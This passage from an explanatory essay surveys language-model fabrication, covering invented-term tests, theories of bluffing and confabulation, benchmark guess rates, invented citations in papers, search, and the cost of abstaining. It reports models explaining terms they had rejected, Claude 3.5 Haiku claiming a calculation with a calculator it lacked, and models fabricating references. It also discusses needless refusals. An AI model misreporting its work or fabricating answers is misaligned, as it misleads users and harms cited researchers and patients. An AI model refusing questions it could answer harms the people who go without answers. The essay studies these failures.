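Gemini 3.6 Flash and the GPT-OSS model could usually reject a nonexistent term when asked whether it existed, but they often went along with questions that assumed it did. Gemini wrongly accepted that such terms existed only 6% of the time, but explained what they meant 42% of the time. The gap was even bigger for GPT-OSS.

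A model that tended to reject anything odd would do well on invented terms even without knowing they were invented, so Jung and Gonen compared the invented terms with common real ones. Most models declined much more often on the invented terms, so they were at least partly selective. But the models that declined most on invented terms also tended to decline more on real ones, which suggests that some of their success came from general caution.

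Larger models did not always do better. The Llama model with 70 billion weights explained 51% of the invented terms, compared with 26% for the one with 8 billion. Qwen3 improved up to 14 billion weights but got worse at 32 billion. In a hand check of 64 replies that declined to explain a term, 17% still included invented or incorrect information about related subjects.

The behaviour seems relevant to real but obscure facts too. Across models and types of question, the rate of declining on invented things correlated strongly with the rate on rare real things (0.78), but only weakly with the rate on common ones (0.31). One limit of the test is that a term missing from a large collection may still exist. A later web search flagged as real 4.6% of the terms checked, though removing them did not change the findings. Another limit is that a model can sometimes guess the meaning of an invented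 medical term from its parts, whereas it has no reasonable way to date a train crash that never happened.

### Bluffing, confabulation or bullshit

People make up answers in different ways, and researchers disagree about which of them best describes what language models do. A bluffer knows they are guessing and hides it. Someone who confabulates produces a false memory without meaning to deceive. Confabulation often follows brain damage, and patients are typically confident in what they report. A bullshitter, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, doesn't care whether what they say is true.

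The case that models bluff is that they often give an answer despite having some sign that it is wrong. The older Gemma model answered while its feature for missing information was unusually active, and Gemini explained terms that it would usually say don't exist. Most tests also create an incentive to bluff.

Guessing can raise a test score whether or not the test-taker knows it is guessing, so the incentive to guess doesn't show that the model is bluffing. Even if researchers can detect a sign inside the model that an answer is a guess, that sign may play no part in producing the answer. Kazei found no feature specific to false answers in Qwen3. They looked like the model's normal way of answering, only without the fact. A bluff should involve something more, because a bluffer has to recognise that it doesn't know the fact and then hide this.

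The word "confabulation" does not suggest deceit. Kazei defines it as a reconstruction that the model does not recognise as wrong, and prefers it to "hallucination", which implies a false perception. The Karpathy error fits this definition well, because the features that normally accompany a known answer were active when the answer was false. Psychologists have proposed that confabulation requires two failures, one in retrieving a memory and one in checking it. A similar division is possible in language models, where Fu and colleagues found that recall and self-judgement peak in different layers.

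The comparison with human confabulation is weaker if a model can recognise its error when asked in a different way. A patient who confabulates usually stands by the false memory even when shown evidence against it, whereas GPT-4 rejected most of its invented claims when asked about them separately. The narrower use of "confabulation", for answers that change between attempts, describes only the output and leaves open what the model represents internally.

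In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argue for calling ChatGPT's output "bullshit" because "hallucination" and "confabulation" both suggest a system that tries to report the truth and sometimes fails. In their view, ChatGPT is designed to produce text that looks like human writing, and it is indifferent to truth even when its answers are correct. They call this "soft" bullshit, which requires no intention to mislead. "Hard" bullshit requires that intention, and they are more cautious about whether ChatGPT has any intentions.

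Base models fit this description well. "Pickleball" was a likely way to finish the sentence, and the response did not depend on whether Michael Batkin played it. The Transformer Circuits Thread article also uses Frankfurt's term for an assistant. When asked to work out the cosine of 23,423, Claude 3.5 Haiku claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have. The researchers found only a guess and no sign of a real calculation, though their method could have missed one.

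An assistant that declines to name Batkin's sport is harder to call indifferent to truth, because its answer depends on a signal that roughly tracks whether it has learned about the person. Post-training that rewards correct answers also makes the model's output depend partly on what is true, even if the model has no concern for truth in the human sense. Hicks and colleagues could reply that such a signal only makes the output more acceptable to users. But "indifferent" is too strong for the system as a whole if the signal varies with what the model has learned and determines whether it answers.

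On present evidence, confabulation best describes the Karpathy error, and bullshit fits "Pickleball" and the imaginary calculator. The case for bluffing is weakest, because no experiment discussed here shows a model using a sign of its own ignorance to make a false answer more convincing.

The three comparisons imply different things about what happens inside a model before it gives a false answer. If the model is bluffing, a signal of ignorance should be active and should help shape the answer, for example by steering the model toward details that are hard to check. If it is confabulating, that signal should be missing or suppressed by a false signal of knowledge. If it is bullshitting, strengthening or weakening the signal should not change the answer.

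Researchers could use PhantomBench to test whether a model knows it is guessing. They could take invented terms that the model correctly rejects, ask it what those terms mean, and record the activity of its features for unfamiliar names as it answers. If the question's wording switches those features off, the model is confabulating. If they stay active while it writes a definition, researchers could change the features' strength and see whether the definition changes.

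## Can fabrication be removed, and at what cost?

A model that could detect all its guesses could decline to answer those questions, and it would stop fabricating. "Hallucination is Inevitable" proves that every language model must make errors. OpenAI's "Why Language Models Hallucinate" counters that a simple program never states a falsehood if it answers only from a fixed database and a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know". Both arguments are correct, because only the first paper counts "I don't know" as an error when the question has an answer.

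### What the impossibility proof shows

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) treat a language model as a computable function, a procedure that takes a question and always finishes with an output. They put all possible questions in an infinite list and suppose that a truth function, f, gives each question a single correct output. A model hallucinates with respect to f if, at every stage of its training, it gets at least one question wrong.

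The proof uses Georg Cantor's diagonal argument. It lists every model at every stage of its training, numbered from 0, and then defines a set of correct answers that contradicts each one. The correct answer to question 0 can be anything except model 0's answer, the correct answer to question 1 can be anything except model 1's, and so on. Every model on the list is then wrong at least once. To make each model wrong infinitely often, the proof chooses a correct answer to each question that differs from the answers of all models up to that number. The answer to question 5, for example, differs from those of models 0 to 5, so model 5 is wrong on question 5 and on every later one.

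The argument also works for a single model, because its training stages form such a list. It holds regardless of the model's size, design, training text or prompt. It implies that a model cannot remove all its errors by checking its own work.

But the proof defines the correct answers so that every model on the list gets some of them wrong. This shows that every model would be wrong in some possible world, but not that every model must be wrong about the actual one. For example, the number of people now alive is finite, so a large enough table could hold all their birthdays.

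Xu and colleagues also name real tasks at which today's models must fail. One is listing every string of n letters that can be made from two letters. There are more than a quadrillion of these when n is 50, and the number doubles with each extra letter, so any model whose running time grows more slowly soon can't finish the list. This limit concerns computation and has little to do with failing to recall a fact such as a birthday.

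The formal definition counts even "I don't know" as an error, because it allows only one correct output per question. In their discussion, though, the researchers accept that a model may decline any number of questions, and that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They add that their theorem does not cover models that can draw on outside knowledge, such as a database.

OpenAI's counterexample is a program with a calculator and a small database that answers "I don't know" to everything else. The formal definition counts "I don't know" as wrong, so the program gets almost every question wrong even though it never states a falsehood. Its calculator also answers sums that are not in the database. One can use the diagonal argument to construct an arithmetic in which those answers are wrong, but they are right in ordinary arithmetic. The program proves that an error rate of zero is possible,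 though it is useless for most questions.

Neither argument establishes how often a useful model must be wrong. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* that the impossibility proofs cannot explain the errors people meet in practice. A model that failed on every question longer than a million words, and on no others, would be wrong infinitely often without any user noticing. Their result that hallucinations can be made negligibly rare depends on having enough good training data, which is missing for facts like an obscure person's birthday.

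*Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) assumes instead that the world keeps producing situations unlike the training data. For example, no model can have stored the birthday of a child born after its training ended. But the model can still decline to give a date, so under this argument too, it can avoid fabrication by abstaining.

The theorem about rare facts gives a rate, but only for base models that abstain about as rarely as people do in ordinary text. For an assistant, the practical question is how many right answers it must give up to avoid a given number of false ones. A model that is short of memory could have to give up a great many, since Guo and Li proved that no confidence threshold would separate such a model's facts from the falsehoods it accepts.

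### How often current models guess

*AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a regularly updated set of results from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. The test has 3,000 questions on business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The firm's "hallucination rate" is a guess rate. It is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not fully right, a group that also includes partly right answers and abstentions.

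The next table gives the firm's rates for four leading models in autumn 2026. Most of the rates date from October, when the firm published *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), but the GPT-6.2 Astra rate dates from November. The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

| Model | Effort | Guess rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
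| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

At medium effort, Carbon's rate was also 4%, so a figure quoted without its effort setting can mislead. A model that guesses often can still be highly capable. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) placed only GPT-6.2 Astra and one other model ahead of Google's newest on the firm's overall index. A low rate does not show that a model knows much. Earlier in 2026, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate of all, 1%, in MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model with about 1 billion weights.

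A guess rate therefore needs to be read alongside accuracy. Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort was the most accurate model on the test, with 79% of its answers right. The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Fable's net score was 67, so it answered 12% of the questions wrongly. Since it failed to answer 21% correctly, its guess rate was about 12/21, or 57%, close to GPT-6.2 Astra's.

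The same subtraction works for the models that led on accuracy earlier in the year. Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-5.5 first in the spring, and Claude Fable 5.1 later took the lead.

| Most accurate model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or abstained | Guess rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, spring 2026 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, later in 2026 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, late 2026 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |

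When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, even the best models had net scores only slightly above zero. Within a year, false answers fell by two thirds, mainly because the models knew more, as they abstained barely more often than before. Easier questions cannot explain the improvement, because the following October the firm removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

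Gemini 4 Argon makes fewer false statements than Fable but also gives fewer right answers. Versions of Fable 5.2 had the three highest net scores, the lowest of which was 64, so Argon's net score was at most 64. Given its guess rate of 4%, its accuracy was at most about 66%. It gave false answers to at most about 4% of all questions, compared with 12% for Fable.

Which of the two is better depends on the penalty for an error. If each error loses one point, Fable scores 67 and Argon at most 64. If each error loses nine points, Fable scores −29, which Argon would beat with any accuracy above 10%. Users who can easily check the answers might reasonably prefer Fable, while others might prefer Argon.

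The guess rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose Fable learned the answers to 1% of the questions, all of which it had previously declined to answer. It would then have 80% right and 12% wrong, and its guess rate would rise from 57% to 60% with no new false answers. Accuracy has a weight of 10% in the firm's overall index and the guess rate 5%, so the index would fall slightly. The index still gives some credit for abstaining, which nine of the ten benchmarks in OpenAI's review did not.

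### Invented references in new models

References are a good practical test for fabrication because exact titles are hard to memorize, older models often made them up, and anyone can check whether a cited work exists.

In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT to write short literature reviews and tried to find every work it cited. The GPT-3.5 version fabricated 55% of its citations. The figure for GPT-4 was 18%, as *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) notes.

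Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, sent the same prompts to 20 newer models as part of a Stanford project that retested 50 published findings. The models came from eight developers and dated from July 2024 to September 2026. Recent models such as GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely fabricated a citation. In a commentary also called *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, Turner (2026) describes the fabrication rate of the best current models as at or approaching zero.

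Queen and Zou classify the 2023 finding as expired, which they define as the trend across models having fallen to a fifth of the original effect or less. Here that would be at most 11% of citations. A finding can expire even if the effect stays strong in some models, and some did still invent references. Two related problems, hallucinations about niche subjects and made-up names of software packages, had only weakened, as one would expect if rare facts are the last to improve.

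*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports less reassuring results from ten commercial models and 69,557 citations. Improvement over time varied by developer, so results for two leading models may not apply to the rest. Keeping only the citations that three or more models agreed on raised accuracy from 16.5% to 95.6%, which fits the finding by Tan and colleagues that different models seldom share their consistent errors.

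None of the ten models produced a formal citation in 3,030 responses to prompts that did not ask for one. The paper concludes that requests to cite induce the fabrication and that it is not intrinsic to the models. But models also don't invent birthdays when no one asks for them, so the result does not rule out an intrinsic cause. The finding helps users avoid the problem, but it does not explain why the models fail when they have to cite something.

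### Invented references in published papers

Invented references were spreading in the scientific literature while the newest models improved. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. They searched for each title in large academic databases and then, if necessary, in Google Scholar.

Some references had no match even before ChatGPT existed, because of formatting errors or obscure sources. The researchers counted only the increase above that earlier rate as hallucination. By August 2025, the increase was 0.39% of references on arXiv, a server for papers that have not yet been peer reviewed, and 0.27% in PubMed Central, a collection of biomedical journal articles. It was 0.21% on bioRxiv, which covers biology, and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers the social sciences and law. Assuming the trend continued to the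 end of the year, they estimated 146,932 invented references in these four collections for 2025.

Most of the growth was in papers where only a small share of the references had no match, so a few very careless papers do not account for the total. arXiv's moderators missed 78.8% of the invented references, and 85.3% of those in a sample of bioRxiv papers were still there when journals published the papers.

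This method cannot show that any particular reference is invented, and something other than language models could have raised the rate of unmatched references after 2022. But the rate was higher in fields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing (a correlation of 0.44), so language models are the most likely cause.

Estimates of how many references are fabricated depend heavily on how researchers count. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, describes a 2026 letter in *The Lancet* by Topaz and colleagues, who tried to verify 97.1 million references in PubMed Central using PubMed's identification numbers. According to Tay, they found 4,046 fabricated references, or about one in 24,000. Zhao and colleagues estimate a rate of about one in 370 for the same collection in August 2025. Topaz and colleagues counted individual cases, which probably misses many, whereas an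 estimate based on the total increase can include cases that no one has identified.

The growth in published papers is compatible with the improvement Queen and Zou found. The audit by Zhao and colleagues ends in August 2025, a year before the newest models in the Stanford study came out. Papers also take months to appear, and many researchers use older or cheaper models.

The number of invented references in print also depends on how many references people take from models and how many they check. If models invented references a tenth as often but researchers took twenty times as many, the number of invented ones would double. People may also check less as models get better. Someone who finds that half the references are fake will soon look up all of them, but one fake in a hundred is easy to miss.

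Specialists also miss invented citations. Fortune (2026) reported that GPTZero, a company that checks text for signs of AI use, had found them in papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. A few weeks earlier, GPTZero had found 50 that reviewers had missed in papers under review for ICLR, another leading AI conference. GPTZero has a commercial interest in such findings, and ICLR has since hired it to check submissions, but anyone can check whether a cited paper exists. These authors and reviewers work on AI, so nearly all of them must have known that language models make up references.

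The problem also occurs outside academic papers. Hale (2026) wrote in June, in the TechRadar article *A major KPMG report on AI*, that the report by KPMG, an accounting firm, was full of AI hallucinations.

### What search changes

A model that can search does not have to recall a fact from its weights. One page that the search can find is enough for an obscure birthday, regardless of how often the training text mentioned it or how much memory the model had left.

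One of Google's benchmarks has separate tests for answering from memory and answering with web search. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* gives the results on both for three models from late 2025.

| Model | From memory | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6% | 73.2% |

The two tests use different questions, so the difference between the columns does not exactly measure the benefit of search. But the gap between the best and worst of these models shrinks from 46 points to 11, as we would expect if search makes up for differences in what the models have stored.

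Even with search, the models failed on 16–27% of the questions. A model may not search when it needs to, because it detects gaps in its memory imperfectly. If a familiar name triggers an immediate answer, as Karpathy's did with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model doesn't use the search tool. The search may also miss the right page, or the model may misread it.

The web page a model retrieves may also be wrong. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the sharpest rise in invented references, from mid-2024, may reflect the arrival of AI search and research assistants that compile citations from the web. Their check accepted a title that had no record of its own if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited it. An invented title could therefore pass if enough authors had copied it, and a language model that searched for it would find apparent confirmation in published work.

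### Models that store no names

A model that can look facts up may not need to store them. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) tried to keep facts about particular people, places and events out of the weights, so that the model would rely on the evidence in its prompt.

A program replaced the names in the pretraining text with labels such as PERSON184. Each person kept the same label throughout a document but got an unrelated one in other documents. The program left numbers and dates in place. A model trained on this text can learn how people write about births, but it can't connect a birthday with a name. To answer a question, the program replaces the names in the question and the evidence, the model answers using labels, and the program puts the names back. The program missed 10–13% of the names, but the models' accuracy from memory still fell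 almost to chance.

The researchers trained pairs of models ranging from 135 million to 3 billion weights. The models in each pair differed only in whether their training text contained names. In one experiment, the researchers gave Wikipedia search results to a pair with 1.7 billion weights each. The first set of questions in the table is true-or-false, and the other two sets require facts as answers.

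| Questions | Ordinary model: score | Ordinary model: abstained | Model without names: score | Model without names: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 79.6 | 13% | 84.2 | 20% |
| Natural Questions | 35.7 | 11% | 44.9 | 19% |
| TriviaQA | 52.8 | 10% | 63.4 | 17% |

The model without names scored higher on all three sets even though it abstained more often, so most of the extra abstentions must have replaced wrong answers. Random changes to the training text, such as masking words or shuffling names, brought only slight gains, so the improvement seems to come from removing the names.

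Search quality still mattered a great deal. The model without names scored 89.4 when the search found the right passage and 62.7 when it did not. The ordinary model dropped from 86.1 to 54.3. Suppressing recall made a failed search less damaging, but the model still did not always abstain when the evidence was missing.

These models are small, and the researchers trained them further on each benchmark before testing, so it is unclear whether the benefit would carry over to a leading assistant. An assistant built this way would also have to look up even who wrote *The Origin of Species*, which is slower than recalling the name and impossible offline. And with no facts of its own, it would have little to check a web page against if the page was wrong.

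### The price of an honest refusal

Without search, a model can avoid a false answer only by declining to answer or by having more facts stored. Declining also removes some right answers, because a model can't perfectly separate its wrong answers from its right ones.

When Wei and colleagues stopped penalising abstention, their Llama model avoided about 7.5 false answers for each right answer it lost, and their Qwen model avoided 5.8. Going from OpenAI's o4-mini to GPT-5-thinking-mini avoided about 25 for each right answer lost, though those two models also differ in ways other than how often they abstain. For the Llama model, the change was worthwhile if the harm from a false answer was more than about 13% of the benefit from a right one.

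As a model becomes more cautious, it loses more right answers for each false one it avoids. Suppose a calibrated model first gives up the answers that have a 10% chance of being right. It loses one right answer for every nine false ones it avoids. When it gives up answers with a 50% chance, it loses one right answer for each false one. At 90% it loses nine, and at 99% it loses 99. A developer can therefore remove many false answers while losing few right ones, but removing the last few would mean declining a great many questions that the model would have answered correctly. A stated scoring rule can set the confidence below which the model should decline to answer, if the model follows it.

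The two kinds of failure also affect different people. Someone who gets "I don't know" sees the failure immediately and can look elsewhere. They may also complain or switch to another assistant, which hurts the developer. A convincing false answer may please the same user. In *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received*, Hetzscholdt (2026) makes this argument about assistants that describe files they could not open. He writes that critics call visible refusals "over-refusal", while a made-up answer looks like success. The same incentive applies when a model invents a birthday, though his article is a commentary and does not measure how developers weigh the two failures.

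False answers often harm people who never used the model. Reviewers and moderators have to check for invented references, and readers waste time looking for the works they cite. Invented references also give credit to the wrong people. Zhao and colleagues found that when an invented reference named a real researcher, that person had on average 68.8% more publications than the researchers named in comparable real references. The Decoder reports that researchers warn invented citations are entering medical papers that shape clinical guidelines. These errors could then harm patients.

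ArXiv now threatens authors with a one-year ban if they submit unchecked AI output, including invented sources. The policy penalizes authors for failing to check their references, but it doesn't penalize the company whose model invented them.

Needless refusals also do harm that is hard to see. A person with a harmless question may go without an answer that the model would have got right, and people with no other good source lose the most. They can't tell that the refusal was unnecessary, because they never see the model's answer. Researchers can identify these refusals only by making the model answer the questions it declined and checking its responses against known answers.
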